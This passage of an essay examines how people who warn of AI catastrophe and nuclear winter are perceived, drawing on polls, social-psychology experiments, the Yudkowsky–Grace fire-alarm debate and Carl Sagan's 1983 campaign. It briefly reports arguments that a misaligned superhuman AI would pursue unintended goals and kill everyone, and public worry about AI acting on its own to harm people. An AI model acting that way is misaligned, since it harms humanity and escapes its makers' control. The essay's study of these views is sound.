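# Warning of a Catastrophe Few Others Fear: How Advocates Are Seen and What It Costs Them

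## What it means to warn of a risk few others take seriously

A warner is a person who urges others, in public or in private, to take a catastrophic risk seriously. A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill a large part of humanity or wreck civilisation, and it counts as an existential risk if it could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. People have repeatedly warned of two such dangers since 1983, nuclear winter and misaligned AI. Nuclear winter is the severe global cooling that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would cause. Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Colleagues, relatives and officials have often seen the people who warn of these dangers as odd, alarmist, religious, self-interested or ill. Sociologists and psychologists can study that reaction and its effects on the warner without first settling whether the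 warner is right.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had both worked on AI risk for more than a decade, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. Writers for Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas at Austin, found its parables and science fiction entertaining and plausible on their face. But they thought Yudkowsky and Soares were badly placed to support their claims, because nobody could yet know whether such an AI would arrive, when, or how it would work. The Ethics Unwrapped writers felt qualified to assess only the historical claims in a chapter called "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", which says that people have often played down catastrophic risks and ignored them.

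Most listeners cannot check the technical argument, so they compare the warning with earlier ones, which have ended in four different ways.

### Four ways a warning can end

| | People heeded it | People ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound warning** | In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. | In January 1986 engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. |
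| **False alarm** | In 1976 US officials feared a deadly influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came. | In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, fearing that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists switched it on. |

The historical examples in Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter are sound warnings that people ignored. Such cases are easy to collect because inquiries after disasters find the earlier warnings. Nobody counts the false alarms that people ignored, since no disaster follows them, so a listener cannot work out what share of ignored warnings deserved attention.

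The table classifies warnings with the benefit of hindsight, but what happens after a warning doesn't always show whether it was sound. If a warner correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten, nine times in ten nothing happens and the warner looks like a crank. If governments act on a sound warning and the danger recedes, they have spent a lot of money and seen no disaster, just as they would have after acting on a false alarm. The ozone case is clearer because scientists measured the damage while it was under way. The influenza officials of 1976 raised a false alarm, but it was arguably reasonable because a new strain had killed a soldier at an army base. The risk of human extinction is especially hard to judge because there is no earlier case from which to estimate a rate.

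Comparing the cost of precautions with the loss they might prevent does not avoid the question of who is right, because the comparison depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which the listener cannot check. If precautions cost C, the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and the precautions would cut its probability from p to q, they are worth taking when (p − q) × L is greater than C. If L is human extinction, the left side can exceed almost any C even when p is tiny. Warners take this as a reason to act under uncertainty. Sceptics reply that the same calculation would oblige everyone to obey any stranger who names a large enough disaster, so a warner must first show that p is more than a guess.

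So listeners look at the person giving the warning. This is sometimes sensible, but a trait of the warner counts against the warning only if it is more common among people who raise false alarms than among people who raise sound ones. That may well be true of a financial interest, but probably not of an awkward manner. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, openly shifts attention from the claim to the person. Its writer considers the dangers unrealistic and asks what incentives lead well-informed people to proclaim them. Explaining a belief by its rewards makes sense when there are other grounds for thinking the belief false. Without those grounds, the same method could be used equally well against anyone whose salary depends on AI being safe.

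### Stigma

A stigma is a trait or belief that lowers a person's standing in others' eyes and affects how they see everything else about that person. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the term its modern sense in *Stigma* (1963). He argued that whether a trait is discrediting depends on what an audience expects, so the same trait may shame a person in one group and go unnoticed in another. Fear of AI catastrophe fits this account well, since it is ordinary in some Californian offices but would seem strange at most family dinners. Goffman's examples included bodily differences, membership of a despised race or religion, and blemishes of character, among which he counted rigid beliefs.

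Goffman also distinguished people whose stigma others already know about from people who can still hide it. A famous warner has to handle the tension in every new meeting, while someone who has told nobody has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much.

An "AI doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, and speakers usually mean the term dismissively. The label is tied to p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero, and that the online argument between the camps has become tribal. Because specialists disagree so widely, lay listeners have little expert consensus to defer to.

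### What AI researchers answer

Saying that few others take a risk seriously can mean that few people believe in it, that many believe in it but few rank it first among their concerns, or that many worry about it but few say so aloud. The difference matters to advocates because more evidence will not move people who already agree but have other priorities. It also explains why surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other.

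The largest of these surveys comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024. About 7.6% began the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. An open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered it named existential risk, and the team presents this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

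The 3% figure counts only researchers who ranked existential risk first, so it leaves out anyone who gives extinction a real chance but finds fraud or propaganda more pressing. The answers fell into some fifty categories, and the most common, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4%, and less if some answers fell under two categories, so the worry is a minority one on any count. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete because these related worries were counted separately.

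Field asked about agreement instead. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, too few to account for the result. Yet 43% of the same people agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. And 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Because 78% and 43% add up to more than 100%, at least about a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. The two views are compatible, since someone can want colleagues to watch for a danger that the newspapers exaggerate. But the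 78% therefore includes many people whom someone warning of catastrophe would count as opponents.

In a 2023 survey that used yet another approach, 2,778 AI researchers estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above one in ten. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. This objection weakens the numbers more as forecasts than as a record of what researchers will say when asked, and as such a record they are consistent with the 3%.

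Low response rates weaken all such results, because people with strong opinions may be more likely to reply. Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety concepts, and he concludes that teaching the concepts would help. But the same pattern would appear if only people who were already worried bothered to learn the terms.

### What the public answers

By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a month of public warnings, reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. In *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would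 act on their own to harm people, though they wanted development slowed rather than stopped.

"Could potentially threaten" is a weak claim, and "concerned" is ambiguous. A person may be concerned because the event seems likely or because it would be terrible. Headlines add to the ambiguity. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear", while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in a poll saw a moderate risk, and people can see such a risk without being afraid.

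Questions about likelihood give lower and less stable figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% called extinction from AI likely. The gap is far too wide to be sampling error. Other signs of worry did not fall in those months, so differences in wording and sample probably explain much of it. Many people seem not to have a settled opinion on the question.

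Since 2023, though, liberals have become more worried that AI will end humanity. That year YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026) found that the share of liberals with this concern had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had stayed near 45%. General unease about AI hardly changed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in summer 2023.

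Even voters who think AI will probably end humanity rarely treat it as a leading issue. In Jain's poll, just 6% of voters put AI among their two top issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did list AI. They were roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, a rate barely higher than the one in seventeen among voters as a whole. SmarterArticles imagines the same thing at home, where someone reads a safety researcher's warning of human extinction, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email.

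People who worry about AI also tend to worry about different risks from the ones advocates warn about. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). Travis M.'s *Study Report* for Clearer Thinking, a research and education site, covers 403 Americans who rated sixteen concerns in October 2025. They were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, and less concerned about superintelligence. Respondents who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned overall.

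At the end of 2026, many people share the worry of those who warn about AI, but very few treat it as a priority. Polls record what people will tell a stranger in confidence, so they cannot settle whether people say the worry aloud. Many people may privately hold a view while each thinks few others do. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance and have produced it in experiments. The Overton window is the range of positions that politicians and others can voice without losing standing. A majority view may still lie outside the window if nobody knows that most people hold it.

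### Loneliness, neuroticism and gloom about AI

People who attribute such warnings to temperament can cite a study by the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. In June 2023 they recruited 402 US residents through Prolific, an online panel. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how one randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes while the other went straight to the questions. Everyone then filled in scales on attitudes to AI, personality, self-esteem, social competence and loneliness. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that people took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact if they were lonelier, less agreeable, in worse social health or higher in neuroticism, the tendency towards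 anxiety and low mood.

Hedrih's March 2026 headline rests on answers nearly three years old. Even in 2023, 46% of YouGov's much larger sample expressed some concern about extinction, so the number of Americans who "fear an AI apocalypse" depended on the question asked, as it does now.

The link with loneliness may well be real, but it concerns how favourably ordinary people regard AI, not whether they urge others to act. A sample of 402 may include no advocates, and advocates are not a random sample of pessimists. Training, occupation and friendships lead people into advocacy, and voicing an unpopular fear takes some social confidence, so advocates could be more or less neurotic than average. Only a study of advocates would show which. Even a correlation of 0.3, a respectable figure in personality research, leaves 91% of the variation in attitudes unexplained. The patterns also vary between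 groups. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of two samples, less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, whereas earlier research had linked introversion with more favourable views of AI.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Guingrich and Graziano assigned the chatbot conversation at random, but researchers cannot randomly assign loneliness. Loneliness may lead people to see a darker future, or people may lose friends by talking about a dark future, as one would expect if the worry carries a stigma. Something else, such as depression or losing a job, may cause both.

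If someone did show that advocates are unusually anxious people, their warnings alone would be weaker evidence of danger, because they would be prone to warn people with or without good reason. A listener would still have to judge their arguments and data separately.

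## How groups treat a lone warner: the experiments

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on whether people report a possible danger when those around them look calm. Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a small room while artificial smoke came in through a wall vent. The experimenters stopped the trial if nobody reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it. By then the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see.

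Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke, and half of the 24 did so within two minutes of noticing it. Ten more students each sat with two confederates of the experimenters, who posed as participants. The confederates glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, and only one of the ten students reported it. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each participant had been as likely to act as a student sitting alone, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did so in only three of the eight.

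In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), an essay on what such experiments imply for AI risk, Katja Grace finds it unsurprising that a person would defer to two calm companions, since people in groups normally share what they know. The behavior of the groups of three participants is harder to excuse, because none of them knew anything the others didn't.

Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that people take others' calm as a sign of safety. Each student, unsure about the smoke, keeps a neutral face while looking around, sees two other neutral faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Another explanation is that students suspect a fire but fear looking foolish if they react and are wrong. The interviews afterwards seem to support the first explanation. Students who had stayed silent said they had rejected the idea of a fire, and suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog. Two, from different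 groups, thought the experimenters were piping in a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. But almost all of the silent students claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room, which the reporting rates contradict. Their accounts of their own motives were therefore unreliable, and a wish to avoid embarrassment may have shaped what they took the smoke to be.

In another experiment that Darley and Latané published the same year, students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be one of the others having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening too. The students could not see each other, so neither misreading calm faces nor wanting to impress an audience explains the difference. Darley and Latané concluded that each listener left the job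 of helping to someone else. A person who hears that AI may destroy humanity can likewise assume that governments or experts are dealing with it.

Later studies confirm that the presence of others inhibits people from acting, though usually much less than it did in the smoke-filled room. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when the bystanders knew each other, and when the others were real participants instead of confederates told to do nothing. The psychologist Dominic Abrams repeated the smoke experiment for television and told Grace that people were always slower to react in company, but his team never wrote up the experiment.

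*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* claims that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues report only that the effect is weaker in dangerous situations, and absent or reversed in certain cases. In security-camera footage of public violence in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, somebody did step in during nine incidents out of ten. But someone in a crowd may help even when each member is reluctant. If ten people each have a one-in-five chance of acting, and act independently, at least one will act 89% of the time.

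In a population of millions, then, somebody will almost certainly raise the alarm about any danger that many people can perceive. Well before the smoke experiment, psychologists had begun to study how the others respond.

### Arguing with a dissenter

Stanley Schachter published the classic experiment in 1951. He set up 32 clubs for male students at the University of Michigan, each with five to seven real members and three confederates. At their first meeting, the members discussed what to do with Johnny Rocco, a young delinquent awaiting sentence, and chose a position on a seven-point scale from kindness to punishment. Most favoured leniency. One confederate argued throughout for the harshest treatment, another agreed with the majority, and a third demanded harsh treatment at first, then let the others persuade him to be lenient.

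The members addressed more and more of their remarks to the holdout as they tried to persuade him. In close-knit clubs that cared about the topic, the members who ended up rejecting him most strongly eventually gave up and talked to him less. Members ranked him last when asked whom they would keep if the club had to shrink, and they tended to assign him to the dull correspondence committee. The man who changed his mind was about as welcome as the one who had agreed all along. Members therefore punished the holdout for refusing to change his mind, which is a problem for a warner, who can't give way without ending the warning.

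Later researchers repeated the experiment only occasionally, with mixed results. In 2014 Eric Wesselmann and colleagues reran its most important conditions and again found that groups rejected the holdout, though less strongly. They found less support for Schachter's account of who talked to whom. Groups also tolerate more dissent from members who have already earned their respect. Psychologists call this earned respect idiosyncrasy credit.

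Yet a minority also gains influence by persisting, according to the French psychologist Serge Moscovici. In a 1969 experiment, Moscovici and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom were confederates. When the confederates called every slide green, the other four called slides green in 8.4% of their answers. That fell to 1.3% when the confederates said green only two-thirds of the time, and it was 0.25% in groups without confederates. Moscovici inferred that people take a consistent minority seriously because its members appear certain and willing to accept the consequences of disagreeing.

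The effect was small and required two dissenters. In a later version, a single dissenter had almost no effect, however consistent. The slides were plainly blue, so the consistent minority was persuading people of something false, and whatever helps persistent warners win converts would help cranks just as much.

Wendy Wood and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of minority influence in 1994 and found that minorities influenced what people said in private more than what they said in public, and affected opinions on related questions more than on the disputed point. A warner may therefore be changing minds without seeing it, because listeners who find a dissenter convincing may still not want to be associated with one.

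### Moral reproach and activist stereotypes

Schachter's holdout disagreed about how to treat a stranger, but many warners also imply that their listeners are doing something wrong, by building a dangerous technology or by ignoring it. Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez tested how people react to this kind of reproach in four experiments published in 2008. In one, students read about a burglary and had to pick the most likely culprit from a set of photographs. The evidence pointed to the only black suspect. The students then read the answers of another supposed participant, who had either picked the same man or refused, saying the task was racist.

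Students who had already done the task disliked the person who refused, but students who had only watched did not. In another experiment, the dislike came from participants' belief that the rebel would look down on those who had gone along. In the last experiment, it disappeared if participants had first written about a quality or value they were proud of. The participants seem to have been defending their opinion of themselves. They did not object to acting on principle in general, since uninvolved observers of a similar refusal preferred the rebel to someone who obeyed.

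These were students reacting to an invented person, but Julia Minson and Monin found a similar pattern with a familiar real group in 2012. When meat-eaters were asked for words they associated with vegetarians, 47% gave at least one negative word, and those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave more of them. On this evidence, if someone refuses on principle to do AI research, a colleague who does the same work has more reason to feel resentment than a stranger who hears the story. The colleague may also have technical objections that are sound regardless of any resentment.

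Another problem for activists is that listeners often have an image of them before they speak. In a 2013 study, Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto asked 228 Americans to describe typical feminists and typical environmentalists. The descriptions were overwhelmingly negative and fell into two main types, militant and eccentric. Common words included "man-hating" for feminists and "tree-hugger" for environmentalists. In the team's last experiment, 140 Americans read an article by a fictitious professor on climate change and the need to live more sustainably. Readers were less inclined to follow the advice if the professor's profile mentioned rallies outside chemical laboratories than if it mentioned fundraising events or no activism.

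Bashir's team asked people what they intended to do right after reading, which may differ from what they did a month later. The result also doesn't show that rallies fail, since a protest may put off one reader but alert a thousand others to the issue. Experiments on protest tactics have tried to measure both effects. But every version in Bashir's experiment gave the same advice for the same reasons, and readers still held the professor's habits against the advice.

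### Pluralistic ignorance

Each silent student in the smoke-filled room may have been uneasy but thought the others were calm, which would be pluralistic ignorance on a small scale. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early case that Daniel Katz found in a survey he published with Floyd Allport in 1931. Most white fraternity members at Syracuse University said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members did object, and they consistently voted to exclude them.

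In a small group, people misjudge what others think because they misread the reactions they see. In a large population, they can't see most people's reactions, so they judge from the people they notice, who tend to be the loudest and most extreme. Publishing an accurate poll might correct the mistake in a large population, but it wouldn't help three people in a room who see smoke.

The best evidence from whole societies concerns climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries from 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed that only 43% of others were. The gap averaged 28.7 percentage points across countries, ranging from 12 in Thailand to 44 in Guinea. In the United States, Gregg Sparkman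 and colleagues found in 2022 that 66% to 80% of the public supported major climate policies, while the average American estimated 37% to 43%.

Part of the gap may come from people overstating their own generosity, since saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit them to anything. A respondent who guesses that 43% would pay could be right about how many actually would. This objection applies less to the American findings, which are about support for policies. Telling people the true level of support has had mixed results, according to Powdthavee and Geiger, though it seems to help most where the gap is large.

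Pluralistic ignorance would also help explain why most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI but few treat it as a priority. The AI polls from Quinnipiac, YouGov and Pew can't show whether it does, because the figures cover only respondents' own views. Researchers would also have to ask the same people how many others share their concern, and compare the two answers. Silence is weak evidence of pluralistic ignorance, because people who know that others are worried may still prefer to talk about something else.

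### The dispute over fire alarms

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to explain why so few people were acting on AI risk. He argued that people who see smoke under a door think they hesitate because they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are actually afraid of looking foolish. His evidence was that people leave when a fire alarm rings, even though an alarm is a weaker sign of fire than smoke. Everyone knows that everyone else hears the alarm, so nobody loses face by leaving.

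Yudkowsky predicts that no event will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. He expects every sign to be open to argument. When a computer beat the best human players at Go, observers could conclude either that AGI was closer than they had thought or that Go was easier. Even inventors have failed to foresee their own breakthroughs, and outsiders know less than they do. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

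Yudkowsky also suspects that many researchers who call AGI distant are saying what sounds respectable. At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively.

Yudkowsky offers a test for readers who think AGI has an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years but feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what should be done. If their hesitation vanishes, he says, it was never really about the date. But other people's agreement would also be evidence that the plan was a good one, so even someone with no fear of embarrassment could reasonably feel surer.

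Grace agrees that people show less concern when others are watching, but she doubts that an alarm removes this effect. In Abrams's rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) provides firmer evidence. A fire alarm sounded while 150 people, tested one at a time, worked on a task alone, beside a confederate who ignored the alarm, or beside one who left. Half did this in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy. Even with the alarm sounding, people were less likely to leave when the confederate stayed than when they were alone, and more likely to leave when the confederate left.

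Grace thinks that when alarms do empty a building, it is often because an authority decided in advance that everyone must leave, or because the noise is unbearable. She also points out that people have acted on many dangers without any comparable signal. Worry about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering began with a few scientists and spread as they gathered evidence and others joined them. Each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next person to do so. The same process can make a fear grow well beyond what the evidence supports, a pattern that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named an availability cascade.

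Grace's deeper objection is that embarrassment about fear may be a small part of a general awkwardness. She finds it about as hard to wear a cape in public, to be the first to dance or to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, though none of these looks fearful. Perhaps a person who gets up to leave is implicitly inviting others to follow, and dreads that nobody will. If so, announcing "I'm just unreasonably cautious" would make it easier to leave, whereas it would make it harder if the problem were shame at being afraid. Grace guesses that the announcement would help, but she bases this only on introspection.

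Grace is also not sure that the silent groups were wrong, since the smoke was harmless and people on their own may be too easily alarmed. She still thinks social pressure discourages people from showing fear somewhat more than it encourages them to, and she suspects that the world will agree to act on AI too late. Her disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. Yudkowsky tells people waiting for a clearer signal to stop waiting. Grace tells them to keep judging the evidence while correcting for the wish to fit in, and to make it easier for others to speak, for instance by having people discuss a worry in pairs before raising it in a large group.

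Events since then partly support both of them. By September 2026 most Americans told pollsters they worried about AI, although no single event had settled the question. That looks like the gradual spread Grace described. But Yudkowsky had predicted that experts would keep disagreeing however obvious the signs became. He imagined future sceptics objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and specialists' estimates of p(doom) still differ widely.

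### From one session to years of advocacy

Experiments can separate cause from effect much more easily than studies of real advocates can. Latané and Darley decided who sat alone and who had company, so they could be confident that company caused the silence. Schachter's holdout was an actor playing a part, so his position must have caused the rejection. In real life, someone who was already hard to get along with may be readier to take up an unpopular cause.

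But the sessions lasted an hour or so at most, and the participants were mostly strangers, so the experiments can't show whether rejection fades as colleagues get used to a warner or gets worse each time the subject comes up. A spouse of twenty years has reasons to stay besides agreeing about AI, but also has to hear about it far more often than Schachter's students had to discuss the Johnny Rocco case. Participants in the smoke experiment could also see the smoke and cough from it. Most people know of an AI catastrophe only as an argument about the future, so they depend even more on what others seem to think.

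A group's reaction is also a poor guide to whether the warner is right. Schachter's results don't suggest that the members would have been kinder to a holdout with better arguments. The men who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider were wrong and the engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch were right, but both could have cited the experiment. Warners are mistaken to treat rejection as a sign that they are right, as are listeners who take a warner's oddness as a sign that the warning is wrong.

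Unlike the participants, advocates can also leave and find people who agree with them. Grace suggests that a first dissenter who attracts even one companion may start a group whose members gain more from each other's approval than they lose from everyone else's mockery. Inside such a group, the pressures that Schachter studied fall instead on the member who has begun to think the danger is exaggerated.

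## Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

Carl Sagan was probably the best-known scientist in the United States when he began to warn of nuclear winter in 1983, so he had a great deal of standing to lose. He was an astronomer at Cornell University, had won a Pulitzer Prize and had presented *Cosmos*, a television series that reached hundreds of millions of people. According to a common story, other scientists lost respect for him because of the warning.

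### The 1983 paper

The warning rested on *Nuclear winter*, a paper that Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published in *Science* in December 1983. The work had begun with Mars, which was covered by a dust storm when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the upper air and left the ground unusually cold. Sagan, Pollack and Toon applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth and calculated a cooling of a fraction of a degree, in line with measurements. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Turco realised that the smoke would also cause cooling and coined the term "nuclear winter".

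The group's argument starts with smoke from burning cities, which they estimated by multiplying the area on fire by the fuel per unit of area, the share of that fuel that burns and the share of burned fuel that turns into smoke. Hot air carries the smoke upward. City smoke is rich in soot, which absorbs sunlight, so the surrounding air warms and less light reaches the ground. The ground cools because it keeps losing heat as infrared radiation, which passes through smoke much more easily than sunlight does. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.

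In the main scenario, the two superpowers set off 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it against urban or industrial targets. Howard Maccabee, a physician with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, summarised the results in *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in Reason. The fires produced 225 million tons of smoke, and the temperature fell to −23 °C after three weeks and took three months to rise above freezing. The group found that many wars of several thousand megatons could reduce sunlight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* misreports these temperatures as drops in the global average, which would include the oceans.

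The most surprising scenario used only 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, and produced almost as much cooling. But it involved 1,000 explosions, all over cities. Brian Martin, a sociologist of science who studied the dispute in 1988, thought readers could easily take it to mean that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter. He wrote that an attack on more realistic targets would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

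The five scientists called their results "necessarily imprecise". Their one-dimensional model calculated how temperature varied with height but not from place to place, so it had no winds or coastlines, and it used yearly averages instead of seasons. They noted in the text that the oceans would moderate the cooling, but Martin found that most readers missed this because the abstract and tables highlighted the results for land.

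### From Parade to Congress

Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, whose director, Clarence Syvertson, was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration. In late 1982 Turco and Toon flew to Cornell to recruit Sagan. Morrison, a former student of Sagan's who also worked at Ames, writes in his memoir *Carl Sagan* that they wanted Sagan's technical help and his influence to counter objections within NASA. Pollack later telephoned Sagan about Syvertson, and Sagan persuaded the director to drop his opposition.

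Sagan announced the findings before Science printed them. On 30 October 1983 his article, also called *Nuclear Winter* (1983), appeared in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement that reached more than ten million Americans. He gave the baseline temperature as −25 °C and warned of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He conceded that the group might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder, but he thought further unpleasant surprises were more likely. He asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, caution meant assuming that the results would be better or worse than calculated.

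The next day he told a conference in Washington that he wished his account "were only a ghost story" (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). Soviet scientists joined the conference by satellite. The paper appeared on 23 December. That winter, Sagan (1983) argued in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs* for cutting nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe.

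His chief opponent was Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that Teller called the projections "premature" and that his associates thought they might be two or three times too severe. Yet an internal Livermore study from the same year, described by Portside (2024), found that a full-scale war could cool continental land by up to 30 °C. The five scientists' main scenario implied a drop of about 35 °C. Some people at the laboratory were therefore much closer to Sagan's view than its public comments suggested, although 30 °C was the upper limit of the study's estimate.

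Teller also supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. If a fairly small number of warheads could cause a nuclear winter, a shield that let some through would not prevent one. In 1984 Teller and Sagan argued their cases before Congress. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer", according to the historian Andrew Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Teller didn't deny that the climate might cool, but said the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know. The same year, Robert Jastrow and a few other physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think-tank that supported the missile shield and pressed news organisations to balance criticism of it with favourable views. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, argue that the shield's supporters attacked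 Sagan first and then science in general.

Congress also ordered the Department of Defense to assess the theory. In its 1985 report, the department accepted that nuclear war might harm the climate and concluded that this strengthened the case for the existing US policy of deterring war. So officials could take the danger seriously and still reject the policies Sagan wanted.

### The scientific objections

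The critics' strongest argument concerned how much smoke there would be and where it would go. Sunlight fades exponentially as smoke thickens, so an error in the smoke estimate makes a large difference to how much light gets through. If a layer of smoke lets through 2% of the sunlight, a layer with a tenth as much smoke lets through about 68% (0.02 to the power 0.1). Some weapons-effects experts whom Maccabee cites thought the five scientists had overestimated the smoke by a factor of ten.

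The group also assumed that the smoke would spread evenly over the whole Northern Hemisphere at once, but gaps would let in far more light. If the same smoke covered only half the hemisphere at twice the thickness, the other half would have full sunshine, and average sunlight would rise from 2% to about 50% of normal. Maccabee added that warm oceans would heat the land, that firestorms were less likely than the group supposed, and that the smoke would cause rain, which would wash much of it out. He also argued that military planners would target missile silos and bases before cities, but conceded that many military targets are in or near cities.

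Maccabee's comparison with the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora is weaker. The volcano threw about 200 million tons of particles into the stratosphere, close to the tonnage of smoke in the main scenario, and the Northern Hemisphere cooled by less than one degree. But volcanic particles mostly scatter light, while soot absorbs it, as he explains earlier in his article.

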